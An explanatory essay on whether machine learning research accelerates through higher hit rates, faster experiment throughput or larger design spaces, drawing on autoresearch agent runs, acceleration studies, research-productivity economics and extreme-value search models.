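# Why machine learning research speeds up: fewer attempts or a larger design space

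## What do "fewer attempts" and "a larger design space" mean?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program, called a model, gets its behaviour from data rather than from hand-written rules. Researchers look for better recipes for producing models, largely by trial and error. They change something in the recipe, run it, measure the result and keep the change if the result improved. The research can therefore be described as a search through possible recipes. When the search speeds up, the reason may be that researchers need fewer attempts to find a recipe that is good enough, or that they can now try recipes that nobody could have tried before.

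Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to make its outputs fit example data. The loss measures how badly the outputs fit, so lower is better. For a language model, it measures how poorly the model predicts the next piece of text. Compute is the amount of calculation that training takes, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). The architecture is the model's structure, meaning how many layers of calculation it has, how wide they are, and which layers feed into which. A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher chooses before training starts, such as the size of each adjustment.

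The LSTM (long short-term memory network) and the Transformer are two architectures for processing text. The LSTM reads a text one piece at a time and keeps a running memory. The Transformer, which dates from 2017 and underlies today's language models, lets each piece draw directly on other pieces, however far away. This takes a lot of computation for long texts. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites earlier work in which LSTMs were more efficient at small scale, while Transformers gain as compute grows.

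Researchers often compare two training methods by their compute-equivalent gain. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an innovation that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss has a gain of 2. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function of compute. If the old method uses compute $C$ and the new one matches its performance with $C/f(C)$, the gain at $C$ is $f(C)$. The gain measures how much less compute one training run needs, not how many recipes someone had to try before finding the better one.

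A design is a complete recipe (architecture, training method, data and settings), and an attempt means trying one design and measuring it. The design space is the set of designs that a group could build and test with its current knowledge, tools and compute.

### The arithmetic of attempts

A small, well-documented case of the search is "autoresearch", a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs the training for five minutes, keeps the edit if the loss fell, and starts again. Over two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements (Kahn, *The Karpathy Loop*, 2026). Its hit rate, the probability that one attempt succeeds, was about 1 in 35. The same 20 changes cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%.

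Call the hit rate $p$, and suppose that every attempt has the same chance regardless of what came before. The expected number of attempts $E$ then follows from a short argument. The searcher always makes one attempt. With probability $1-p$ it fails, and the searcher is back at the beginning with $E$ attempts still to go. So $E = 1 + (1-p)E$, which gives $E = 1/p$. Calendar time also depends on throughput, the number of attempts per unit of time. Writing $r$ for throughput:

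$$\text{expected time} = \frac{1/p}{r}$$

The number of attempts needed for a success varies widely around its average. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. With a hit rate of 1 in 1,000, that chance is only 63% after 1,000 attempts and reaches 95% after about 3,000.

In real research, $p$ rises as researchers learn from failures and falls as they use up the easy improvements, so the assumption that it is constant doesn't hold. The formula is still good enough to separate three changes that people tend to confuse when they say that research "got faster": a higher hit rate, a higher throughput and a larger design space.

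Throughput is the easiest of these to change without changing the others. SkyPilot, which makes a tool for running jobs across computer clusters, gave an agent 16 GPUs for Karpathy's task instead of the usual one. Throughput rose from about 10 experiments an hour to about 90, and the agent reached its best loss in about 8 hours, compared with 72 hours on one GPU. Both are ninefold improvements, but the match means less than it seems to because the one-GPU run was simulated.

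Even here the separation isn't perfect. With one processor the agent tries a change, looks, and tries the next. With 16 it ran grids of 10 to 13 experiments at once, and SkyPilot credits these with exposing interactions between settings that one-at-a-time search would miss. So some of the extra throughput may have turned into better aim. (There is a cost on the other side: the agent has to choose a whole batch before it has seen any of the results.)

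Forecasters of AI progress make the same distinction. In the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), automated coding lets a project implement experiments faster, while better "research taste" means choosing better directions and experiments and learning more from each result. The essay *You can't skip exploration* also separates throughput from "modelling efficiency", the amount of general insight a researcher gets from a given experiment. A failed attempt can still make later attempts more likely to succeed.

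### A worked example

An imaginary group has a design space of a million designs. A thousand of them reach the target loss of 3.0, and the best reaches 2.8. The group picks designs at random and tests ten an hour. Since one design in 1,000 reaches the target, the group should expect to need 1,000 attempts, which would take 100 hours.

Now suppose the group learns to recognise bad designs in advance and skips them, so that 1 in 50 of its attempts succeeds. It needs 50 attempts, 20 times fewer, and finishes in five hours. Suppose instead that the group doesn't learn to do this, but buys more machines and tests 90 designs an hour. It still needs 1,000 attempts, but they take about 11 hours.

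Neither change helps if the target is a loss of 2.7, because none of the million designs in the space reaches it. So $p$ is zero, and $1/p$ has no finite value.

Then somebody invents a new component that lets the group build nine million more designs. Of these, 100 get below 2.7, and the rest miss even the old target.

| What changes | Attempts to reach 3.0 | Hours | Attempts to reach 2.7 | Hours |
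|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 100 | impossible | never |
| Better aim (20 times) | 50 | 5 | impossible | never |
| Higher throughput (90 an hour) | 1,000 | 11 | impossible | never |
| New component | about 9,100 | about 910 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| All of these together | about 455 | 5 | 5,000 | 56 |

The row for the new component shows that a larger design space makes the old target *harder* to hit, at least for a group that samples blindly from everything it can build, because most of the designs the component adds are bad. A sensible group with the old target would not use the component. The new target is now possible, but 10,000 hours is more than a year. The group can hit it quickly only if it also has good aim or high throughput. The last row holds only if the group's skill at spotting bad designs carries over to the new ones, which it may not.

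*AutoML-Zero* (2020) measured a case of the same trade-off. It searched for whole learning algorithms built from basic mathematical operations, a far more general space than the usual one of ready-made parts. This space contained good algorithms, but they were extremely rare. Even for linear regression, which means fitting a straight-line relationship and is about as easy as such tasks get, random search found one acceptable algorithm in every ten million it tried.

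### When is a design reachable?

In the example the new component takes a design from impossible to possible. Most real cases are less clean.

A design can be in the space, and a group can have everything it needs to build it, yet the group may be very unlikely to find it. Suppose each attempt has a one in a billion chance of landing on the design. If the group can make 10,000 attempts, its chance of success is about 1 in 100,000. Even at 90 attempts an hour, finding the design would take nearly 1,300 years on average.

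In *Large Discovery Models*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) pair a language model, which proposes designs, with a statistical model that predicts how well each design will do and how uncertain that prediction is. They point out that a mathematically defined space can contain designs beyond a search's "effective reach", either because the space is too big for the procedure to get to them or because the statistical model has no basis for a meaningful prediction about them.

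They then separate three activities. Exploitation picks designs that the search already expects to be good. Exploration tests designs that it can formulate but is unsure about. Discovery changes what it can formulate, reach or model, so testing an untested design is not enough to count as discovery. Their own run on Karpathy's task seems to include changes that meet this definition of discovery and changes that don't. The system narrowed the model from 768 units to 640, which only changed a setting that the program already had. It also added a memory for short runs of text, which gave the program a new setting. The memory brought the largest improvement of the changes they list.

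The same paper turns the distinction into an equation. Let $R(x)$ be the true score of a design (higher is better), $x^\star$ the best design in the whole space, $x_t$ the design tried at round $t$, and $R^\star_A$ the best score among the designs the search can currently propose. Then

$$R(x^\star) - R(x_t) = \underbrace{\left[R(x^\star) - R^\star_A\right]}_{\text{discovery gap}} + \underbrace{\left[R^\star_A - R(x_t)\right]}_{\text{optimisation regret}}$$

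The optimisation regret is the loss from searching the available designs badly, and choosing attempts better or making more of them can reduce it. The discovery gap is the loss that arises because the best designs are not yet available, so searching the available ones more carefully cannot close it.

In this equation, Yu and colleagues count a design as available if the search has any chance above zero of proposing it. A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any program, so nearly every design counts as available, even one with a one-in-a-billion chance, and the discovery gap almost vanishes. Their informal notion of effective reach is more useful, and *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (Shu, 2026) makes it precise by defining a design as effectively reachable if the search will visit it within its budget with probability at least $\alpha$, for some threshold $\alpha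 > 0$.

With a budget of 10,000 attempts and a threshold of 1%, a design needs a hit rate of about one in a million to count as reachable. If the threshold is 50%, it needs about one in 14,000. Whether a design is reachable therefore depends on the searcher, the budget and the confidence threshold, which someone has to choose because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

This is why the line between "fewer attempts" and "a larger design space" is partly a matter of degree. Suppose better theory raises the group's chance of landing on that design from one in a billion per attempt to one in 10,000. The expected number of attempts falls by a factor of 100,000. The group's chance of finding the design within its budget also rises from almost zero to 63%, so the same improvement can correctly be described as letting the group do something it couldn't do before. A reasonable convention is to say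 that an improvement saved attempts if the searcher already had a realistic chance of reaching the target within its budget. Otherwise, the improvement extended the searcher's reach, by making it possible either to build a new design or to find one that could already be built.

*AutoML-Zero* shows how much the search method matters. As the tasks got harder, evolutionary search, which makes small changes to the best candidates found so far, vastly outperformed random search in the same space.

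Sorting cases by the kind of change, with hyperparameters as "search" and architecture as "new design", doesn't work. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that the boundary between the two is an artefact of separate research communities, since the number of layers is as much a choice made in advance as any other setting. In the SkyPilot run, for instance, the agent doubled the model's width. This is usually considered an architecture change, but the agent made it by changing one number in a file that it could edit from the start.

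Recombination is hard to classify as either fewer attempts or a larger design space. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) distinguishes tuning a design whose main choices stay fixed, recombining established parts, and expanding the space beyond those parts, which has the greatest potential but is the hardest to pursue reliably. A recombination uses only known parts, so it was already in the design space. But ten slots with ten options each make ten billion combinations, and 10,000 random attempts would cover only one in a million of them.

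Searching harder in the wrong region can achieve very little, as a toy benchmark by Shu illustrates. Each task had 101 candidates arranged along a line, with one or more valleys of low scores, where lower was better. Each search had a budget of 45. Random sampling and step-by-step improvement, when confined to the region around the starting point, each reached the valley with the best candidate about 21% of the time. Random sampling over the whole line reached it 99% of the time. Shu built many of the tasks with the best valley outside the starting region, so the percentages don't measure how often real research gets stuck like this.

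### Fixed and moving targets

So far the target has stood still. Whether a search looks productive depends a great deal on whether it does.

In *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), an automated search over language model designs produced 305 valid candidates, and 203 of them, about two in three, beat a fixed reference design. Karpathy's agent managed 1 in 35, but every edit it kept became the new version to beat. The two systems worked on different tasks, so their hit rates can't be used to rank them, but the difference in targets alone could produce a large gap. The best candidates in *Auto-Research Arena* were nearly tied, and each was measured only once, so the experiment could not show that any one was better than those ranked next to it. Most of the 203 would have failed if they had needed to beat the current best by a clear margin.

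A search also slows down when each new design has to beat the best one so far, even if the searcher gets no worse. In the SkyPilot run, the first 200 or so experiments lowered the loss by 0.022, the next 220 by 0.004, and the last 200 by almost nothing. The agent was as fast as before and had learned more about the problem, but fewer of the designs it could reach were better than its current one, and the improvements were smaller. SkyPilot concluded that going further would take new architectural ideas or longer training runs.

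The choice of target also changes how large a past advance appears. Gundlach and colleagues compared the same two architectures, an LSTM and a modern Transformer, at two loss thresholds. The Transformer was 7.9 times as compute-efficient at a threshold of 3.4 and 29 times as compute-efficient at the stricter threshold of 2.5. They also show that successive models can appear to improve exponentially against one baseline and not at all against another.

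## Has machine learning research become faster or more productive?

AI models have improved faster at difficult tasks since 2024, but public records for completing a fixed task with fewer resources show no clear change of pace. Neither measure accounts for how much research effort went in. Economists who divide progress by research effort usually find that each step takes more effort than it used to.

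### Four measures of capability

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI tested whether the pace of progress had changed on four measures of what AI models can do. The first is its own Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts many standard tests, called benchmarks, on one scale. The second is the "time horizon" used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The third combines several mathematics benchmarks, and the fourth comes from WeirdML, where models write code to solve unusual machine learning problems.

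Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, meaning a constant pace. For time horizons it used the logarithm, so a constant pace there means steady doubling. Another was two separate lines, one for "reasoning models", which write out long working before they answer, and one for all other models. A third allowed a single bend. The remaining five can get steadily steeper, and the most extreme of them reaches infinity at a finite date.

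A flexible curve can fit the past well and still predict badly, so Epoch compared the curves by cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the early data and measured the error in its predictions for the next six months. Then it added one more observation and repeated this.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The two-line model predicted best across these three. In that model, reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since, which is about twice the slope on a logarithmic scale. But several of the steepening curves also predicted well, so it is unclear from the data whether the pace changed once or is still increasing.

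WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fitted it best. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on these conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

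"Reasoning" also refers to several changes that arrived within a few months of each other. Companies let models do more computation while answering, and they made heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The models also began to produce written reasoning. A released model with one of these changes usually has the others, so a trend line through released models can't show how much each change contributed. To measure that, someone would have to train models that differ in only one of the changes.

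Later scores give a rough check on whether the faster pace lasted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has an ECI of 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026. Scores therefore rose 20 points in about 14 months, then 16 points in about 13. The pace roughly held, with no sign of a further increase, though three models are far too few to measure a trend.

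### Records on fixed tasks

In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush collected public records of discoveries and looked for changes in slope, with January 2026 as the most likely date for an effect of AI. Seven of their series track algorithmic improvement.

| Series | What improves | Recent history |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT speedrun | Time to train a small language model to a fixed loss | Little progress from January to August 2025, regular progress since; five contributions credited to AI |
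| CIFAR-10 speedrun | Time to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy | An AI system cut the 2.59-second record by about 23% |
| Hutter Prize | Compressed size of 1 GB of Wikipedia | No new record since October 2023 |
| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial optimisation program | Gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in the releases of 2022 to 2025 |
| MIPLIB | Best known solutions to a library of optimisation problems | Largest waves in late 2019 and early 2020 |
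| Stockfish | Playing strength of a chess program on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 |
| Matrix multiplication | Proved limit on how fast the work grows with matrix size | Exponent down from 2.3737 to 2.371339 since 2010 |

None of the seven series showed a clear acceleration. Only the two speedruns are contests in training models, so there is less evidence about machine learning itself than the number of series suggests. The speedruns are also the only series with records credited to AI, and METR adds that uncredited AI use may explain some of the regular nanoGPT progress since September 2025.

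By contrast, disclosures of software vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could use, have risen sharply. The data-transfer program cURL disclosed 9 in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. The encryption library OpenSSL went from 6 to 39 by early August, Firefox from 210 to 342, and Microsoft from 1,243 to 1,927 by the middle of that month. AI is explicitly credited with finding about half of the OpenSSL flaws but only 1.3% of Microsoft's. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used has grown much more slowly. In mathematics, METR judged an acceleration likely but hard to measure. By August 2026, AI had helped to solve three problems from well-known lists, one of them only in part, and METR considers this weak evidence.

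METR finds the flat optimisation series puzzling because in January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported improving on the best known result for all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost. METR offers four possible reasons for the gap between fields. People may be spending far more on searching for vulnerabilities. Language models may be better suited to some problems than others. Poor data may hide an acceleration. Companies may also be making discoveries that they don't publish.

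Company announcements show that AI finds efficiencies inside laboratories. Google DeepMind announced that its AI system AlphaEvolve had sped up one calculation used in training its Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to raise the efficiency of text generation by more than 15%. These announcements don't show that the total rate of such findings has gone up, because nobody outside the companies has a record of them over time. Outsiders may also be working with weaker tools than Anthropic's own staff, because the company limits how much its public model Fable 5 helps with building frontier language models.

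The way each series counts success probably matters as well. Every new vulnerability adds one to the count, however many people have already found, but each new optimisation record has to beat the last one, so many more attempts may bring few new records.

### How capability can accelerate when efficiency does not

Training efficiency is only one of the things that make models more capable. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the term "effective compute" for the computation available to developers, adjusted for better algorithms. Suppose better algorithms multiply effective compute by three each year and larger budgets multiply it by four. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, or about 3.6 doublings. If larger budgets start to multiply it by eight instead, it grows 24-fold, or about 4.6 doublings, and capability accelerates even though algorithms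 are improving at the same rate as before.

Budgets have grown. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Growth at a constant rate, however fast, would not by itself make the trend steeper, but moving more of the budget into reinforcement learning and longer answers could do so for a while. The LessWrong post on time horizons predicted that the slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute.

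Another reason is that a contest records only the improvements its rules reward. The nanoGPT contest measures how long it takes to train a model to predict text well enough. A method that lets a trained model reason longer about a mathematics problem doesn't reduce that time, although Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks.

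Model capability is a poor measure of research. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) points out that estimating how much of a capability gain came from AI doing research also requires estimating how much came from human researchers and extra training compute. The gain also can't be seen until a model that includes it is finished.

### Progress per unit of effort

Research can speed up simply because more people do it. Research productivity corrects for this by dividing the rate of improvement by the effort behind it:

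$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\dot A / A}{S}$$

Here $A$ is the level of the technology, $\dot A/A$ is its growth rate, and $S$ is the effective number of researchers.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the standard study of research productivity. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of about 35% a year (continuously compounded). The study measures research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and dividing it by the wage of highly educated workers. Between 1971 and 2014, effort rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed the same. The amount of effort that produced 35% annual growth in 1971 therefore produced only about 2% in 2014, and research productivity fell by an average of 6.8% a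 year.

How far chip research productivity fell depends on whose spending counts. The fall is 8-fold under a narrow definition of chip research, 26-fold under a broad one, and 347-fold for Intel alone, largely because Intel was tiny in 1971. Bloom and colleagues also found that research productivity fell about 5% a year for crop yields and, since the 1930s, 41-fold for the US economy as a whole.

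Tamay Besiroglu's *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) applied the same idea to machine learning. According to the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, the paper measured effort by the number of different authors who published on a topic, and progress by benchmark results, with 56 separate measures for computer vision alone. Effort grew a great deal but the growth rate of progress did not visibly rise, so productivity fell by the definition above.

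### Returns to software research

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted a more general equation, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

$I$ is the research input and $\theta$ is a constant. $\lambda$ measures how much progress speeds up when the input grows, and $\beta$ measures how much it slows as the technology improves. Their ratio, $r = \lambda/\beta$, is called the returns to research effort. If the input grows steadily by 1% a year, the technology eventually grows by about $r$% a year. Forecasters care whether $r$ exceeds 1 because, in a simple model where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, progress then keeps accelerating. Even when $r$ exceeds 1, research productivity falls as long as $\beta$ is positive, meaning that a constant input produces slower and slower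 growth.

The chess program Stockfish has the best data. Its developers run every proposed change through a public testing system, so Erdil and colleagues could use tests completed per day as the input. This is close to a direct count of attempts, whereas most such studies have to count people or money. For the output, they converted rating points into computing time, treating 100 points as equal to about a doubling of speed.

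They estimated $\lambda$ at 0.39 and $\beta$ at 0.48, so $r$ is about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. With these values, doubling the number of tests makes progress only about 31% faster. Each doubling of the program's efficiency cuts the pace by about 28% if the number of tests stays the same. The history also has one large jump, in 2020, when the developers introduced a small neural network to evaluate positions.

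A cruder method, applied to the same program, divides the annual growth in efficiency (55%) by the annual growth in tests (23%). This gives 2.4, almost three times the better estimate.

For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of efficiency growth to work with. They combined it with the number of authors publishing on the subject and with deliberately vague starting assumptions.

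| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Median estimate of $r$ | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (logic problems) | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Only the interval for SAT solvers lies wholly above 1. The intervals are valid only if the equation is right and authors are the right thing to count, and one data point per field isn't enough to test either assumption. *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation affects the economy, uses a value of 1.25 from this work and allows about a factor of ten of uncertainty in the parameter derived from that value. In November 2025 Epoch AI, which produced the estimates, described the data behind the debate as shakier than most people realise and called for experiments instead.

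The most worrying omission for machine learning is compute, which researchers need to run experiments. If compute per author rose every year, the true input grew faster than the number of authors. The estimates of $r$ would then be too high, and research productivity would have fallen further than the author counts imply.

### Are ideas running out?

The Moore's law result compares the percentage growth in transistors per chip with the number of researchers. An obvious objection is that transistors per chip and researchers both grew exponentially, so the two kept pace. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* reports the reply of Michael Webb, one of Bloom's co-authors, that a material that fits 5% more transistors on a chip does so whether the chip had a hundred before or a million. Discoveries naturally bring percentage improvements, so percentage growth should be compared with the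 number of people looking for them.

That assumption is plausible for materials, but the conclusion depends entirely on it. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021) redid the calculation assuming that each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. The same chip data then imply that productivity *rose* about 64,000-fold.

Bloom and colleagues had already conceded that ideas have no natural unit, and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. Bloom's group stood by the narrower claim that exponential growth is getting harder to achieve, in a response that Guzey and colleagues printed with their essay. Guzey's group accepts that the unit of an idea makes no difference to that claim, so this objection doesn't refute it. The statement that ideas are running out is a broader claim.

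Slate Star Codex objects on different grounds, arguing that anyone should have expected steady growth from exponentially growing effort. If economic growth had kept pace with the number of researchers since 1930, it would now be about 50% a year. On this view, the finding is real but needs no special explanation, such as a decline in universities, because the easiest discoveries in any field come first.

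Erdil and colleagues raised a more basic doubt about the figures for the whole US economy. The number of researchers and productivity both rose so smoothly that 66 years of data help separate $\lambda$ from $\beta$ only about as much as three independent observations would. Their statistical test could not rule out that the measured research input had no effect.

Old fields may also become less productive while new ones open. Guzey and colleagues note that a study of vacuum tubes would not have predicted the transistor. Bloom and colleagues looked at the whole economy for this reason, since new products count there too. Productivity fell there as well, but this result relies on an economic statistic that Guzey and colleagues reject as a measure of innovation.

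### Hit rate, design space and the average researcher

Research productivity can be split into parts that the search picture from the previous section makes familiar. If each researcher makes $a$ attempts a year, a fraction $p$ of them succeed, and a success improves the technology by $s$ percent on average, then

$$\text{research productivity} = a \times p \times s$$

Suppose a researcher makes 100 attempts a year, 1 in 50 succeeds, and each success yields a 1% improvement, for a total of 2% a year. Productivity halves if the hit rate drops to 1 in 100, if each success yields only 0.5%, or if experiments become so large that the researcher has time and compute for only 50. Data on authors and benchmark scores would show the same fall in all three cases.

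Attempts per person can fall for reasons unrelated to the designs themselves. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents evidence that AI researchers face a growing "burden of knowledge", meaning that they have to learn more before they can contribute. The Stockfish data are more informative because they measure input in tests. The yield per test fell as the program improved, although the data don't show whether successes became rarer or smaller.

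A larger design space can't be identified from these figures either. Stockfish improved rapidly when it gained a neural network in 2020, but a sudden improvement in choosing what to test could have produced the same burst of progress. Falling productivity wouldn't rule out a growing design space, because new designs may arrive regularly without making up for the easy improvements that researchers have used up.

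The figures show that where research effort multiplied and the growth rate stayed level, needing fewer attempts and having a larger design space did not together raise the average researcher's output. Progress continued because more people, with more money and machines, were searching.

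## What do search models say makes progress accelerate?

In the simplest model of search, research productivity falls even if researchers stay equally skilled and better designs never run out. Each attempt produces a design whose score is drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Progress is measured by the highest score so far, so an attempt matters only if it sets a record.

### How often do attempts set records?

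After $N$ attempts, assuming no ties, each attempt is equally likely to have been the best. The $N$th attempt therefore sets a record with probability $1/N$. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records:

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N} \approx \ln N + 0.577$$

That comes to about 5 records in 100 attempts, 10 in 10,000 and 14 in a million.

The waits between records also get longer. The best of the first $2N$ attempts is equally likely to fall in either half, and if it falls in the first half, the second half contains no record. So a searcher who has made 1,000 attempts needs another 1,000 for an even chance of a new record, and one who has made a million needs another million.

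*A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994) uses a search model to explain why US inventors received roughly 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, even though industry employed more and more researchers. In the model, which builds on one that Robert Evenson and Yoav Kislev published in 1976, researchers draw ideas at random, and an idea earns a patent only if it beats every earlier idea for the same product. The rate of patenting per product then equals current research effort divided by all past research effort, whatever the shape of the distribution the ideas are drawn from. If effort grows by 5% a year, this ratio settles at about 5%, so the flow of patents stays constant while the number of researchers keeps rising.

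Companies might instead have patented a smaller share of their inventions, which would produce the same figures. Kortum found no support for this in surveys of research managers, but the surveys didn't settle the matter. The journal version, *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997), became the starting point for much of the later theory.

### How much better is each record?

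The number of records doesn't show how far each one moves the frontier. That depends on the distribution's upper tail, meaning how quickly very good designs become rare. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proved a theorem that connects the two. Let $\bar F(x)$ be the chance that one draw scores above $x$, and let $Z_N$ be the best of $N$ draws. For any continuous distribution, $N \bar F(Z_N)$ settles down to a random quantity with a mean of 1 as $N$ grows. Leaving out the randomness,

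$$\bar F(Z_N) \approx \frac{1}{N}$$

So the best score, $Z_N$, is roughly the score that only one draw in $N$ would beat. Substituting a specific tail for the score distribution and solving for $Z_N$ shows how it grows with $N$.

With an exponential tail, $\bar F(x) = e^{-\lambda x}$, each extra point of score makes a design rarer by the same factor. This gives

$$Z_N \approx \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln N$$

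and each tenfold increase in attempts adds the same amount, $2.3/\lambda$. With a Pareto tail, $\bar F(x) = x^{-\alpha}$, outstanding designs are much less rare. Here $Z_N \approx N^{1/\alpha}$, and each tenfold increase in attempts *multiplies* the best score by the same factor. (These symbols describe the tail and are unrelated to the $\lambda$ in the equation for research returns.)

The table applies the theorem to five tails. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans, has the thinnest.

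| Upper tail | Long-run growth of the best score | 1,000 draws | 1 million | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | $\ln \ln N$ | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Normal | $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ | 3.1 | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| Exponential, $\lambda = 1$ | $\ln N$ | 6.9 | 13.8 | 27.6 |
| Lognormal | about $e^{\sqrt{2 \ln N}}$ | 22 | 116 | 1,135 |
| Pareto, $\alpha = 2$ | $\sqrt{N}$ | 32 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Which row fits machine learning designs isn't obvious, and it depends partly on the scale. If the logarithm of a design's efficiency has an exponential tail, then its efficiency has a Pareto tail. The same series of records would rise in equal steps on a logarithmic scale and by equal percentages in efficiency itself.

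If the flow of patents is constant and productivity grows at a steady percentage rate, the average patent must improve on its predecessor by the same percentage however good the predecessor was. Kortum proved that only a Pareto distribution has this property. Productivity then grows at $1/\alpha$ times the growth rate of cumulative research.

Steady growth here requires ever more attempts, and the increase needed is large. Kortum cites econometric estimates of $1/\alpha$ that are generally below 0.1, which means that doubling all the research ever done would raise productivity by about 7% at most. With values that low, industrial research explains only 10 to 20% of observed productivity growth, so either the estimates are wrong or the model is missing something large.

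### What does better aim buy?

Suppose a group learns to throw out nine bad designs in ten without testing them, and never throws out a good one by mistake. Each attempt is now ten times as likely to exceed any high score. In general, a hit rate that is $k$ times better turns $\bar F(x)$ into $k \bar F(x)$, and $N$ attempts do the work of $kN$. Under an exponential tail,

$$Z_N \approx \frac{\ln (kN)}{\lambda} = \frac{\ln N}{\lambda} + \frac{\ln k}{\lambda}$$

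The better aim adds $(\ln k)/\lambda$ once. It doesn't appear in the term that grows.

Take a group that makes 1,000 attempts a year with $\lambda = 1$.

| After year | Blind search | Aim ten times better from the start | Aim ten times better after year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 10.8 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 8.7 | 11.0 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 11.5 | 10.9 |
| 50 | 10.8 | 13.1 | 13.0 |

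The group that aims better from the start makes as much progress in one year as the blind group makes in ten, but from then on both improve by the same amount each year.

The last column is closer to what an outside observer would see. In the year after its aim improves, the group gains 1.1 points, about six times as much as the blind group. Each new attempt is worth ten times as much as an old one, but the new attempts take a while to make up nearly all of the total. Progress is faster during that time, and a chart that ended in year 6 would show a sharp acceleration. By year 10 the annual gain is down to 0.2 points and still falling.

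With a Pareto tail, a $k$-fold improvement in the hit rate gives a one-off gain of a factor of $k^{1/\alpha}$, or about 3.2 for a tenfold improvement when $\alpha = 2$. Percentage growth after that is again unchanged. A better hit rate can sustain progress only if it keeps improving. Doubling it every year has the same effect as doubling the number of attempts, without the expense of running them.

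That can't go on forever in a finite space, because a searcher with perfect aim finds the best design on the first attempt and then can't improve on it. In practice the benefit may end much earlier, because the formula assumes $k$ is the same at every score, and it may not be. Knowing which designs will crash or learn nothing helps a beginner, but it may not help in choosing between two designs that are both nearly as good as the record.

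### Interdependent parts

In the models so far, a design is a single thing with a single score, but real designs have parts, and changing one part often disrupts others.

John Muth's 1986 model is the one-part case, with cost in place of score. Each attempt draws a cost at random between 0 and 1, and the searcher keeps the lowest so far. If the current cost is $c$, the next draw beats it with probability $c$ and, when it does, lowers it by $c/2$ on average. The cost falls by about $c^2/2$ per attempt, and the exact average after $t$ attempts is $1/(1+t)$. That average reaches a tenth after 9 attempts and a hundredth after 99.

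*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) extends this to designs with many parts, using a simplified version of a model by Auerswald and colleagues. The searcher picks a part at random and redraws the costs of that part and every part that depends on it, $d$ parts in total. If their combined cost falls, the searcher keeps all the new versions, and otherwise keeps all the old ones.

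The trouble is that $d$ random draws have to come out well together. If all costs are at a tenth of their maximum, a part that affects only itself improves in one attempt out of 10. When each part affects three others, so that $d = 4$, the chance is $0.4^4/4!$, or about 1 in 940. In the long run

$$\text{cost} \propto t^{-1/(\gamma d)}$$

where $\gamma$ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. With $\gamma = 1$, halving the cost takes twice as many attempts when parts are independent, and 16 times as many when $d = 4$. The number of parts has no effect on this exponent.

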